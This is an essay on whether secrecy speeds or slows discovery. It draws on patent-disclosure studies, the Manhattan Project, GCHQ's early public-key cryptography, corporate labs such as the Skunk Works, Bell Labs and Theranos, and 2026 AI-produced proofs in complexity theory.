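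In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions. European offices already published applications after 18 months, so the new law changed the timing only for the American patents. After the change, the American patents were cited more often and sooner.

Inventors also seem to have duplicated each other's work less. Nearly identical patents became less alike, while distant but related ones became more alike. Applicants were also less likely to abandon their applications, perhaps because they had learned earlier that someone else was already working on the same thing. With earlier information, inventors apparently moved away from direct rivals and picked up useful ideas from more distant work, rather than all copying the leader.

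After the 1999 law made patent applications public earlier, publicly listed companies whose patents had previously spent longer in confidential examination raised their research spending more. A difference of one standard deviation in that delay went with about 4% more spending. Png's research on trade secrets suggests that secrecy can also encourage spending, so the effect on incentives probably depends on what kind of protection inventors keep. Under the 1999 law, they could still obtain patents.

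The European comparison probably understates the effect of disclosure on American inventors. Anyone could already read about inventions with European applications there after 18 months, and some American inventors did, though perhaps rarely. Inventions worth patenting in both places are also more valuable than average, so disclosure may not have the same effect on others. The spending result depends on the assumption that firms with slow and fast patent examinations would otherwise have changed their budgets in the same way.

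### What happens before there is something to share

Nearly all these studies start after a first discovery.

| Study | What already existed | Whose later work it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | An invention ready for a patent | Other inventors and the original firm |
| de Rassenfosse and colleagues | An invention ready for a patent | Other inventors |
| Williams | A sequenced gene | Scientists and developers of diagnostic tests |
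| Murray and co-authors | An engineered mouse | Other academic scientists |
| Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu | An invention described in a patent application | Other inventors and listed companies |
| Iaria and colleagues | A shared body of research before 1914 | Scientists who lost access to new work from abroad |

This makes them good evidence of how much secrecy harms other people. The estimates count different things, so they can't be averaged, but losses of 20% to 40% in follow-on work are common enough to take seriously. The estimates also come from different periods and fields, so it would be surprising if the same hidden flaw explained them all.

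The studies provide much less evidence on whether closed work helped the original discoverers. A 1942 secrecy order came after an inventor had developed a radar component and applied for a patent, so it couldn't have protected her from ridicule while the idea was half-formed, or stopped her from following the fashion in her field. Celera's restrictions applied to genes it had already sequenced. If closed working conditions had brought one of these discoveries forward by three years, and secrecy afterwards had delayed everybody else by two, a study that starts with the finished discovery would record only the two-year delay.

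The wartime study follows the original inventors, but only to see what they did next. Small firms left the fields where officials had taken control of their inventions, which shows that compulsory secrecy can discourage a firm from starting another project. Researchers who chose to work in secret, or whose employer still rewarded them, might have reacted differently. Defence scientists, for instance, had colleagues inside the classified system who could read and use their work.

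The study by Iaria and colleagues comes closest to measuring early-stage discovery. They studied scientists who had yet to make their next discovery, and counted new concepts and exceptional papers as well as total output. Their evidence suggests that early-stage researchers do worse when they can't see the best work in their field. But the study doesn't show what would have happened if American biochemists had kept reading German papers and stopped publishing their own, so it is evidence against isolation rather than secrecy.

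The study of mice offers some evidence that easier access leads to new directions of research, but those directions started from an animal that somebody had already made. None of these natural experiments measured the effect of secrecy on a first discovery. To do that, economists would need an event that closed some projects to outsiders at the start, left similar projects open, and let both groups read the same outside research.

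## Classified government research

Governments have run some projects in secret from the start, before anyone had made the discovery they were looking for. Nobody ran matching open projects alongside them, so their histories are weaker evidence than the natural experiments.

### Groves's compartments

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, between 1942 and 1945. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, hid the project from the public and hid each part from people working on the others. In a passage of his memoir that the blog Isegoria reprinted in 2025, he wrote that each member understood his own part, "that, and nothing more". Scientists at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley knew about their own work but not the work elsewhere. Production workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state did not know what their plants were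 for, according to Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014).

Groves wanted the same rule inside Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that would design the bomb. The physicist Edward Condon, its deputy director, resigned over the security arrangements on 26 April 1943, about six weeks after the first staff arrived. He told the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, that compartmentalisation meant attempting an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". He thought it would stop the laboratory from working properly with the other sites.

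*Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) describes difficult contact between the Manhattan Project's sites. From June 1943, named representatives of Los Alamos could discuss chemistry, metallurgy and some nuclear measurements with the Chicago laboratory, but not the design of reactors or weapons. The bomb designers also needed to know when they would receive usable amounts of uranium and plutonium, but the estimates they got that summer were vague and contradictory. The Los Alamos governing board warned that working without better estimates would certainly cause delays. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the Oak Ridge plants until November.

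David Hawkins and his co-authors do not estimate how much time was lost. Hawkins, who wrote the volume on the war years, had been one of Oppenheimer's administrators, so he saw the dispute from the laboratory's side.

### Free discussion inside the fence

Many of the scientists Oppenheimer wanted to recruit had already worked on secret war research, and they strongly opposed compartmentalisation. Groves let them talk freely within the laboratory, and in return they accepted a remote site, censored mail and tight limits on travel. By June 1943 staff could read any document that would help them work more effectively, and nobody regulated conversation, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*.

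The most controversial part of this arrangement was a weekly colloquium, which the physicist Hans Bethe suggested and Oppenheimer started in May 1943. Regular attendees would learn about most of the laboratory's problems and its progress on them. Groves called the colloquium a major security hazard. He and Oppenheimer eventually agreed that scientists could attend but technicians could not, and that speakers would not discuss production schedules or work at other sites. Groves was right to worry about leaks, because two Los Alamos scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were independently passing information about the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

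Oppenheimer defended the colloquium as necessary for solving hard problems, but Hawkins thought it was difficult to justify on narrow technical grounds. In his account, people got most of their technical information from group meetings, seminars, reports and ordinary conversation, while the colloquium mainly gave them a sense of shared responsibility. If free discussion sped up the work, the colloquium may have contributed less than everyday contact did.

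Visitors also provided criticism that the staff could not. When the Danish physicist Niels Bohr arrived in December 1943, the daily demands of production had drawn the physicists away from basic questions about fission. His interest led to new experiments and calculations that answered several of them. Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on the motion of fluids, gave the nuclear physicists a practical understanding of his field, in which they had little experience. A closed laboratory can therefore get some outside criticism by letting in a few well-chosen people, but it has to know whom to invite, and those people have to be available, as Bohr was only because he had escaped from occupied Denmark.

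### The move to implosion

Los Alamos began with two ideas for setting off a bomb. The gun method fires one piece of nuclear material into another, and the implosion method uses explosives to squeeze the material. William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of ordnance, gave priority to the gun because it resembled ordinary artillery. Department of Energy historians say Seth Neddermeyer, who ran the early implosion tests, worked in relative obscurity.

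The mathematician John von Neumann visited Los Alamos late in 1943 and suggested that a much faster implosion would work better and need less nuclear material. On 28 October the governing board decided to strengthen the implosion programme. In practice its priority rose slowly, because the engineers had organised their work around the gun design and could not change direction quickly, as Hawkins explains in *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the official history. By the end of the year, implosion had the same priority as the gun.

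By the summer of 1944, measurements confirmed that reactor-made plutonium contained an unwanted isotope that would set off the reaction too early in a gun-type bomb. The project's leaders abandoned the plutonium gun design on 17 July. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion the same month, and the first test succeeded a year later. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, the project went "from doubtful to probable" between July 1944 and April 1945.

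This episode is some evidence that internal openness helped the laboratory change course. By the time the plutonium gun failed, the board had been building up work on implosion for almost nine months. Von Neumann could discuss the central design problem with the people working on it, and the division heads, who all sat on the board, could compare the two methods and move staff between them. Under Groves's original rule, fewer people could have seen that implosion mattered to the whole project.

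But the laboratory initially favoured the familiar gun method even though its scientists could discuss implosion freely. It treated implosion as a standby for about six months, and the plutonium gun remained a major programme until measurements ruled it out. There was no compartmentalised laboratory to compare it with, so nobody can say how much longer the work would have taken if the scientists had been kept apart.

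### Goldberg's case for Groves

The historian Stanley Goldberg thought that popular accounts gave too much credit to the Los Alamos scientists. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, argued that their work was crucial but was only one of many critical components, and that Groves understood this. Goldberg had begun his research with the common view of Groves as a bumbling bureaucrat. He came to regard him as "a genius at putting large organizations together", according to Isenstein (1995), in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*

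Groves had to coordinate as many as 160,000 people in 39 states and Canada, so he divided the work into manageable pieces and then combined the results. Someone building a uranium plant could do the job well without knowing how the bomb would work, and had fewer distractions as a result. This is a better argument for compartmentalisation in production than in early-stage research, because a manager can divide up a job only after somebody knows what the pieces are, and the Los Alamos scientists were still finding that out.

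The Manhattan Project also had advantages unrelated to secrecy. It had about $2 billion to spend. On his first day, Groves demanded the highest priority for materials, and he got it by threatening to tell the president that the head of the supply board disagreed with the president about the project's importance. The war made it easier to recruit leading physicists and gave them a reason to put aside their own research. Any of these could account for the project's speed.

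Other countries' projects help to separate the effect of secrecy from these advantages. Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* lists groups in the United States, Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan that began to study military uses of uranium in 1939 or 1940. Several of these governments kept the work secret, but only the United States had a bomb by 1945. In the summer of 1942, British scientists understood the bomb's mechanism somewhat better than the Americans did, but Britain couldn't attempt a programme on the American scale because other urgent war work occupied so many of its physicists and so much of its industry. Money and industrial capacity therefore explain the American success better than secrecy does.

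The discovery that made the project possible also came from open science. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported their discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938. By April 1939, groups in three countries had independently worked out roughly how many neutrons each fission released, a number that helps determine whether a chain reaction is possible. Physicists began to withhold their results only in 1940. The Manhattan Project is evidence about developing a published discovery in secret, including some very uncertain research, but not about whether physicists working in secret would have found fission sooner.

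### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

Cryptography allows a more direct comparison, because secret and public researchers made the same discoveries and dated their papers.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. This was a problem for armed forces, which needed vast numbers of keys. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, assumed like everyone else that sharing a key was unavoidable. He recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone. Under the report's proposal, the person receiving a telephone call would add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear the noise, but the receiver could subtract it because he knew what he had added.

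In January 1970 Ellis wrote an internal paper proving that people could, in theory, exchange secure messages without first sharing a key. His proof used impossibly large tables, so his colleagues still had to find a practical method. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but working out which two primes produced the answer is hard. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, later found a simple way for two people to create a shared key in public. With very small numbers, it works like this:

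1. Both people agree openly on the numbers 3 and 17.
2. The first secretly chooses 4. She works out 3⁴, which is 81, divides it by 17 and sends the remainder, 13.
3. The second secretly chooses 6. He works out 3⁶, which is 729, divides it by 17 and sends the remainder, 15.
4. The first works out 15⁴ and the second works out 13⁶. Both divide by 17 and get a remainder of 16, which is their shared key.

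An eavesdropper sees 3, 17, 13 and 15, but not 4 or 6. She could find the secret numbers here by trying every possibility, but with very large numbers this would take far too long.

The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman independently proposed encryption without a shared secret in 1976 and published the same key exchange later that year. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case.

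| Idea | Internal GCHQ paper | Public paper | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages are possible without a shared key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A practical method using large primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Simple key exchange | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

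The last figure is probably too low, because Ellis wrote that Williamson had the idea long before he wrote it up. GCHQ kept all three discoveries secret until December 1997, more than 20 years after outsiders published the first. Diffie accepted that the British had made the same discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

### Why GCHQ was first

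GCHQ's lead doesn't prove that secrecy helped Ellis have the idea. Intelligence agencies employed cryptographers full time when few people outside government worked on the subject, and military users had brought GCHQ the problem. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) says that Ellis had also read a report that the US government had classified. Secrecy didn't isolate GCHQ, because it could read public research as well as secret research.

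GCHQ did have room for Ellis, who questioned what everybody else believed. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh quotes a colleague who remembered him as quirky and ill-suited to the daily business of his department, but exceptional at coming up with new ideas. "You had to sort through some rubbish sometimes," the colleague added. This fits the argument that closed groups protect unusual ideas from ridicule, but Diffie was just as unconventional and had the same idea without that protection.

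The next step took longer in secret. Cocks's practical method came three years and ten months after Ellis's proof, whereas RSA came ten months after Diffie and Hellman's first paper. Ellis wrote that his number theory was weak, so he had to leave the practical method to others. At GCHQ only colleagues with access to his paper could try, while any mathematician could work on Diffie and Hellman's problem. Public research would be expected to move faster when a discovery takes several steps, because more people can attempt the next one. But this is a single comparison, and the public researchers may have had better luck.

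Outsiders also did much more with public-key cryptography than GCHQ did. It became the basis of most common internet security protocols, according to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a US government profile. GCHQ was still considering applications at the end of 1977, and the first military device to use public-key methods dates from the 1980s, according to Schneier. When they met in 1982, Ellis told Diffie "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*.

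Schneier argues that GCHQ found the mathematics but never understood why it mattered. Armies pass keys down a chain of command and rarely need to send secure messages to strangers, whereas businesses and private citizens do. His claim that GCHQ did not see the idea as a solution to key management is hard to reconcile with Ellis's account, which starts with that problem. But he is probably right that people with different needs saw different uses, such as the digital signature, which lets a stranger check who sent a message.

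Public researchers tried some approaches that GCHQ had not anticipated, including one based on the knapsack problem, which is to find the numbers in a list that add up to a given total. The early knapsack schemes were insecure, and Shamir broke the best known of them in the early 1980s. So open research produced a wider range of methods after the first discovery, and other researchers could find the faults in them.

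### An attack kept secret for 16 years

In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, an encryption method that the US government adopted for general use. The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, advised on the design. By 1974 the IBM team had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack many encryption methods, and learned that the NSA already knew about it.

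An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, such as in a single digit, and compares the coded versions. If some differences appear more often than chance would predict, she can use them as clues about the key. IBM's designers chose the components of their standard to make such patterns rare. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that they had kept their reasons secret at the NSA's request.

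Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack, differential cryptanalysis, and published it in 1990, about 16 years after IBM had found it. They noticed that the Data Encryption Standard resisted it surprisingly well. In the meantime, critics had suspected that the standard's unexplained components hid a deliberate weakness, and other designers had published encryption methods without knowing that they needed to defend against the attack. Biham and Shamir broke one of these, a Japanese method from 1987 called FEAL.

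In this case, secrecy helped IBM and the NSA protect an important standard, and it let the NSA keep a technique it could use against foreign codes. It also left outsiders with weaker encryption methods, and they had to rediscover the technique themselves. Once the attack was public, designers began to test new methods against it, and researchers developed related attacks. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published one called linear cryptanalysis, and IBM's standard had much less protection against it. The IBM team had apparently not foreseen this attack, although the NSA may have.

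### The Seitz report

Late in 1969 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, asked a task force to review the classification of military research. The physicist Frederick Seitz led it, and the members included Edward Teller, who had worked at Los Alamos. The task force concluded that the department could usefully cut classified technical information by as much as 90% (Defense Science Board, 1970).

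They advised leaving research and early development generally unclassified, because secrecy slows the flow of useful information at home and can stifle criticism. In their view, secrecy is most useful when a design approaches the blueprint stage, because detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques are harder for a rival to reproduce and would help it more directly. After the military deploys a weapon, so many people know about it that tight secrecy may no longer be realistic.

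The task force guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for about five years on average. For vital information, it advised the department not to count on more than one year, because rivals might discover the same thing or steal it. The cryptographic discoveries stayed out of public research for more than a year, which suggests one year is too pessimistic for some subjects. But the task force was concerned with what foreign governments knew, and a foreign agency could have found the same methods and also kept them secret.

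It gave three examples of fields that benefited from openness:

- The American lead in microwave electronics and computers grew after officials decided in 1946 to release wartime research.
- Work on civilian nuclear reactors sped up remarkably after the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s.
- Transistors developed quickly over 20 years of essentially open research, and the task force doubted that they would have done as well in secret.

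None of these cases measures the effect of secrecy. In 1946 engineers were also returning from war work to companies and universities, and in 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. Nobody knows how transistors would have developed under classification. The task force did not compare these fields with similar ones that stayed secret, whereas the studies of wartime patent secrecy orders made that kind of comparison between inventions.

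The members' opinions still deserve some weight, because many of them had first-hand experience of classified research. In 1989, Teller again argued for less secrecy and shorter time limits, according to OSTI's *Dr. Edward Teller's Remarks on Secrecy*. But scientists generally like to publish, so they may notice the drawbacks of secrecy more readily than its benefits.

The task force also explained why wartime secrecy might have done less harm than the same rules would in 1970. During the Second World War, most of the best American scientists and engineers worked full time on classified projects, so even a restricted project could draw on a suitable variety of people. By 1970 many good researchers had little or no connection with military work, so secrecy excluded a much larger share of the people who might have had the right idea. Laboratories doing highly classified work also found it harder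 to recruit the most capable scientists, and one member predicted that American weapons research would become "little better than mediocre" within a decade.

In one passage, the task force said that secrecy in international negotiations allows freer discussion and "a much wider framework of new ideas and proposals". A diplomat can suggest a compromise in private without the public treating it as an official offer, and a scientist might similarly be more willing to suggest a half-formed theory in private. But the task force gave no examples and did not apply the argument to research. Scientists can also talk privately without keeping their results secret for years.

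### How classification can slow a laboratory down

Quist, who wrote for officials who classify information at the US energy department, describes how secrecy hinders communication between scientists. Scientists in open laboratories often hear about outside work through a well-connected colleague, while those in classified fields more often rely on written reports. Compartmentalisation can stop two scientists in the same organisation from discussing a problem even when both have the same security clearance.

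A classified report may have only a few reviewers, none of them expert in its exact subject, so a team can follow a dead end for longer. Quist cites a national panel that found that weak review had led to errors in the Soviet Union, where institutes also duplicated each other's research despite central planning.

Much of Quist's evidence consists of statements by scientists and officials. One research manager at an American weapons laboratory said that unclassified fields made far more progress than classified ones, but Quist gives no figures. Secrecy doesn't always hurt recruitment. In the 1950s Lewis Strauss, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that the best weapons scientists would leave if the government stopped nuclear tests. If he was right, these scientists cared more about doing the work than about publishing it.

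Quist accepts that secrecy is sometimes worth its drawbacks, particularly in wartime. He thinks American physicists probably helped national security when they stopped publishing on fission in 1940. But they kept sending their results to other American researchers in the field, so they hid their work from Germany without isolating themselves from one another. Delaying a rival is also a different benefit from making a discovery sooner, and a government may reasonably accept slower research in exchange for that delay.

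### The failures that stay secret

Historians can study only the secret projects they know about, and these are unlikely to be typical. The Manhattan Project became impossible to hide once the United States used its bombs. A classified project that produces nothing may leave only a few files that no one has a reason to release.

Selective disclosure can make secret research look more successful than it was. Suppose an agency runs 100 secret projects and ten succeed. If it later discloses eight of the successes but only nine of the failures, the success rate will appear to be nearly 50% rather than 10%. Scientists doing open research often don't publish failures either, but outsiders can at least see that a project existed. Gross's study of patent secrecy orders largely avoided this bias, because the orders ended whether or not the inventions had proved useful.

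The bias can also hide successes. Ellis wrote that officials normally let cryptographers reveal a secret only when keeping it clearly has no further benefit. An agency therefore has good reason to say nothing about a discovery that outsiders still haven't made. The known lags in cryptography, from three months to 16 years, all come from cases where public researchers eventually caught up, so longer lags may be missing.

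Ellis wrote a second paper in 1970, on encrypting analogue signals. Hannigan, then director of GCHQ, released it 46 years later along with Ellis's famous paper, and said in *Front doors and strong locks* that it represented a direction cryptography never took. If Ellis had written only the second paper, GCHQ would have had little reason to publish it.

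## Company laboratories and stealth projects

Companies usually choose what to hide, whereas governments tell their scientists what to hide. A company can publish a discovery, patent it, keep it as a trade secret or work in stealth, which means hiding even what it is trying to make.

### Why companies hide early work

The economists Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 American industrial research laboratories in 1994. Managers said secrecy had effectively protected about 51% of their new products, compared with about 53% for a head start over rivals and 35% for patents. They rated secrecy the most effective protection for new manufacturing processes, which outsiders seldom see.

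Patents also give companies a reason to keep quiet early on. In most countries, inventors lose the right to a patent if they describe their invention in public before applying. This secrecy can end on the day the company files. Companies that rely on a head start over rivals have a reason to hide a project for longer, as Celera did by restricting its gene data, because the head start lasts only until rivals know what to copy.

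Start-ups have to tell investors enough to raise money without giving the idea away. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't judge information until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. A stealth start-up therefore tends to confide in a few investors, who may understand the science less well than its rivals do.

Secretive employers also seem to have to pay scientists more. Scott Stern compared job offers that the same biologists had received from different employers, so differences in ability could not explain the results. Offers that let them publish paid roughly a quarter less. Companies that publish little may also lose useful contacts. Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson found that drug companies whose scientists wrote more papers with outside researchers were better at discovering drugs, though good companies may attract better collaborators.

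### A secret workshop with quick tests

In 1943 the US Army wanted a jet fighter within 180 days. Kelly Johnson, an engineer at the aircraft maker Lockheed, built the first one in 143 days with a team of around 130 people. His secret workshop became known as the Skunk Works. It later built the U-2 spy plane, which flew about eight months after work began.

Johnson's rules for running the workshop restricted the number of people involved "in an almost vicious manner" and tightly controlled outsiders' access. They also cut paperwork and required the builders to test their own aircraft early. The workshop therefore combined secrecy with a small team, a clear target and quick feedback, any of which could explain the speed.

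Most of these projects improved a known kind of machine, but the workshop's research on stealth aircraft began at an earlier stage, when few people thought a plane could be almost invisible to radar. In 1975 Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at the Skunk Works, used a paper by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev to find a way to calculate how a flat-sided shape would reflect radar. Ufimtsev had published the paper in Moscow in 1962, and the US Air Force had translated it. The Skunk Works kept its own work secret while using research published in a rival country.

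A closed group can be just as conservative as an open one. Ben Rich, who ran the workshop by then, recalled in his memoir that its own aerodynamicists ridiculed Overholser's design as the "Hopeless Diamond". Johnson bet Rich 25 cents that one of their older drones would be harder to detect, and lost. A quick test of models on a radar range settled the argument by showing that the new shape was about a thousand times less visible.

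### The transistor

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, encouraged staff to talk across disciplines, and its main building had long corridors where they would meet by chance. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first transistor there in December 1947. Bell Labs kept it secret for about six months while it prepared patents and studied the device, then announced it in June 1948.

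William Shockley, who led the group, was unhappy to have missed the original invention. In January 1948 he made an important advance, a different and more practical design called the junction transistor, but told almost nobody. About four weeks later, a colleague, John Shive, presented a result that pointed the same way, and Shockley explained his idea to the room. According to *Crystal Fire*, a history by Michael Riordan and Lillian Hoddeson, he feared that someone else there would think of it first. Internal openness thus led him to disclose an idea he had developed in secret.

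Six months of secrecy were long enough for others to duplicate some of the work. In 1948, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working near Paris, independently built a similar device.

In April 1952 Bell Labs held a nine-day course for 40 companies that had each paid $25,000 towards a licence. Engineers explained how to make transistors and took the visitors around a factory. Markus Nagler, Monika Schnitzer and Martin Watzinger found that the licensing and the courses both contributed to a sharp increase in patents building on the transistor. A patent rarely contains everything an engineer needs to know, so the courses probably helped even people who could already read about the method.

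AT&T had reasons beyond generosity to share the transistor. The government had sued it in 1949 for abusing its monopoly, and other companies' transistors for radios and hearing aids hardly threatened its telephone equipment business.

### A blood test that did not work

Theranos, founded in 2003, promised to run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Investors eventually valued the company at $9 billion. In October 2015, John Carreyrou reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that at the end of 2014 Theranos was using its own device for only 15 kinds of test and ordinary commercial machines for the rest.

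Theranos was secretive internally too. In *Bad Blood*, Carreyrou describes an engineer who had to make blood flow through the device but could not talk to the chemists who designed the tests. When a test failed, he couldn't tell whether the device or the chemistry was at fault. Groves's compartments worked for factories because somebody already knew how the pieces fitted together, whereas nobody at Theranos had that knowledge.

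Outsiders began criticizing Theranos almost as soon as they had anything to examine. In February 2015 the medical researcher John Ioannidis complained in a journal that the company had published almost none of its research. A pathologist who wrote a blog read a magazine profile of the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, found the science implausible and contacted Carreyrou. Researchers in New York then tested 60 healthy people and found that Theranos reported results outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as two established laboratories.

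Secrecy was more dangerous at Theranos because a bad blood test, unlike an aeroplane that can't fly, doesn't obviously fail. It still produces a plausible number, so somebody has to check its results against a reliable test, and Theranos controlled who could do that.

But secrecy wasn't the only problem. Several employees knew the device was unreliable and said so, and an honest company with the same secrecy rules might have listened to them. A jury convicted Holmes in 2022 of defrauding investors. Here, secrecy mainly kept bad news from the investors, doctors and patients who would have acted on it.

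### Apple lets its researchers publish

By 2015 Apple was hiring researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Most came from universities, where their reputations depended on publishing papers, but Apple published almost none. That year Bloomberg reported that academics thought this was hurting Apple's ability to recruit, and that its staff kept to themselves at conferences.

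In December 2016 Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Apple's new head of AI research, announced that its researchers could publish. Their first paper appeared the same month and won a prize at a leading conference the following summer. Apple still kept its products and most of its data secret, so it changed only as much as it needed to compete for staff.

Nobody has measured how many people Apple gained, and Apple was also offering high salaries in a fast-growing field. Still, the episode fits Stern's finding about job offers. It also suggests that secrecy does the most harm when the best people can easily work somewhere more open; engineers who wanted to build spy planes had few alternatives.

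### Studies of trade secrecy

Companies that have not had books written about them may have quite different experiences. Two studies use changes in American state law to examine larger numbers of these companies.

Ivan Png compared companies before and after their states strengthened legal protection for trade secrets and found that secrecy can encourage research spending. Spending rose mainly among large companies and those in high technology.

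Andrea Contigiani, David Hsu and Iwan Barankay studied a rule that some state courts adopted, which let an employer stop a former employee from joining a rival if she would inevitably reveal the employer's secrets. Inventors in those states then did worse than inventors elsewhere, measured by their patents. This may be partly because employers kept inventions secret instead of patenting them. The economists also suggest that inventors had less reason to impress outside employers they could no longer join.

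The two findings are compatible because one is about company spending and the other is about the public output of the companies' inventors. Neither shows how many discoveries the companies made and kept secret.

Evidence on stealth start-ups is thinner. In 2019 Ioana Cristea, Eli Cahan and Ioannidis searched the medical literature for papers from health start-ups worth more than $1 billion. Most of these companies had published little or nothing, so outside scientists have no easy way to find out whether their products work.

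### A hypothesis refuted twice

In autumn 2026, two AI companies made the same discoveries in secret and published them at almost the same time. The discoveries were in theoretical computer science, where mistakes are much easier to detect than in a blood test.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a row of switches can be set to satisfy every rule on a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), uses this picture to explain why the problem is hard. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so ten switches have about a thousand, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

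Clever methods can skip many settings, but Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the number of steps must still grow exponentially. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for the hardest cases with n switches, where c is some fixed number greater than zero. Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that hundreds of other problems are also hard.

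OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis by finding a faster method. Apart from less important factors, this method takes 2^(fn) steps, where f is a constant multiple of log log n/√log n. As n grows, f shrinks towards zero and eventually falls below any fixed c, but it shrinks very slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, f is 1/2 when n is 2^256 and 1/16 when n is 2^65,536.

The method therefore has no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculates that it saves no time on problems with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (switches and rules), because it simply tries every setting. OpenAI's paper had left this figure out. The result also does not settle P versus NP, the most famous open question in the field, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

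AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations on Monday 26 October. Anthropic's paper dates its model's discovery of the core algorithm to 16 October, ten days before the announcements, so each company had solved the problem without the other's result.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | Anthropic's model finds its core algorithm |
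| 26 October | OpenAI publishes its refutation, followed by Anthropic |
| 27 October | Manurangsi, an outside researcher, posts a weaker hypothesis to replace the old one |
| By 28 October | Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali post simpler proofs |
| 29 October | Two manuscripts carry this date and extend the result to other problems |

In his Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow recommended that readers start with O'Donnell's version. *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* (2026) cites the two manuscripts of 29 October and extends the method to yet another problem.

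Outsiders also recovered many of the earlier results in slightly weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, showed that Manurangsi's replacement is equivalent to a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. The new algorithms don't contradict that hypothesis. For one version of 3-SAT, the old hypothesis ruled out any method much faster than 2^(n^0.5) steps, and the 1990 hypothesis still rules out a method that takes 2^(n^0.49) steps.

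This is unusually fast follow-on work, and it could not have started while the refutations were secret. But outsiders had new tools as well as new information. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026), another follow-on paper, used OpenAI's Codex program to help develop parts of the mathematics. The companies also published complete proofs, which gave outsiders much more to work with than a bare announcement would have.

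### Two proofs on one day

On 23 November Anthropic proved another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The conjecture concerns two quantities that anyone can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row:

- The determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3, or −2.
- The permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3, or 10.

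In larger tables, the determinant and the permanent both add up one product for every way of choosing a single number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion products. The minus signs allow shortcuts that let a computer find the determinant in several thousand steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that there isn't one.

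Anthropic and OpenAI proved him right. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix with n rows grows faster than any fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026) compares the two results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as an exponential of (log n)^(4/3), while OpenAI's has the slightly weaker exponent 5/4. Both bounds are far below the roughly 2^n steps that the best known method takes, so much remains to be discovered.

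Aaronson's first impression was that the two proofs used similar techniques. If so, the two laboratories searched in fairly similar directions even though they couldn't see each other's work. Both had access to the same published mathematics, and their models were presumably trained on much of the same text.

The duplication had some value, because one of the two proofs gave a stronger result. But the companies might have learned more if one of them had worked on something else.

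### Feedback from a proof checker

Both companies had an advantage that Theranos lacked, because they could check their proofs with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Lean can detect errors in an AI model's proof without anyone having to read it, so a closed laboratory can correct its own mistakes, much as the Skunk Works did on its radar range.

Lean checks the proof of a statement, but outsiders still have to check that the statement expresses the intended result. Szeider did this for OpenAI's Lean proof and found the statement correct, though its bound is somewhat weaker than the paper's.

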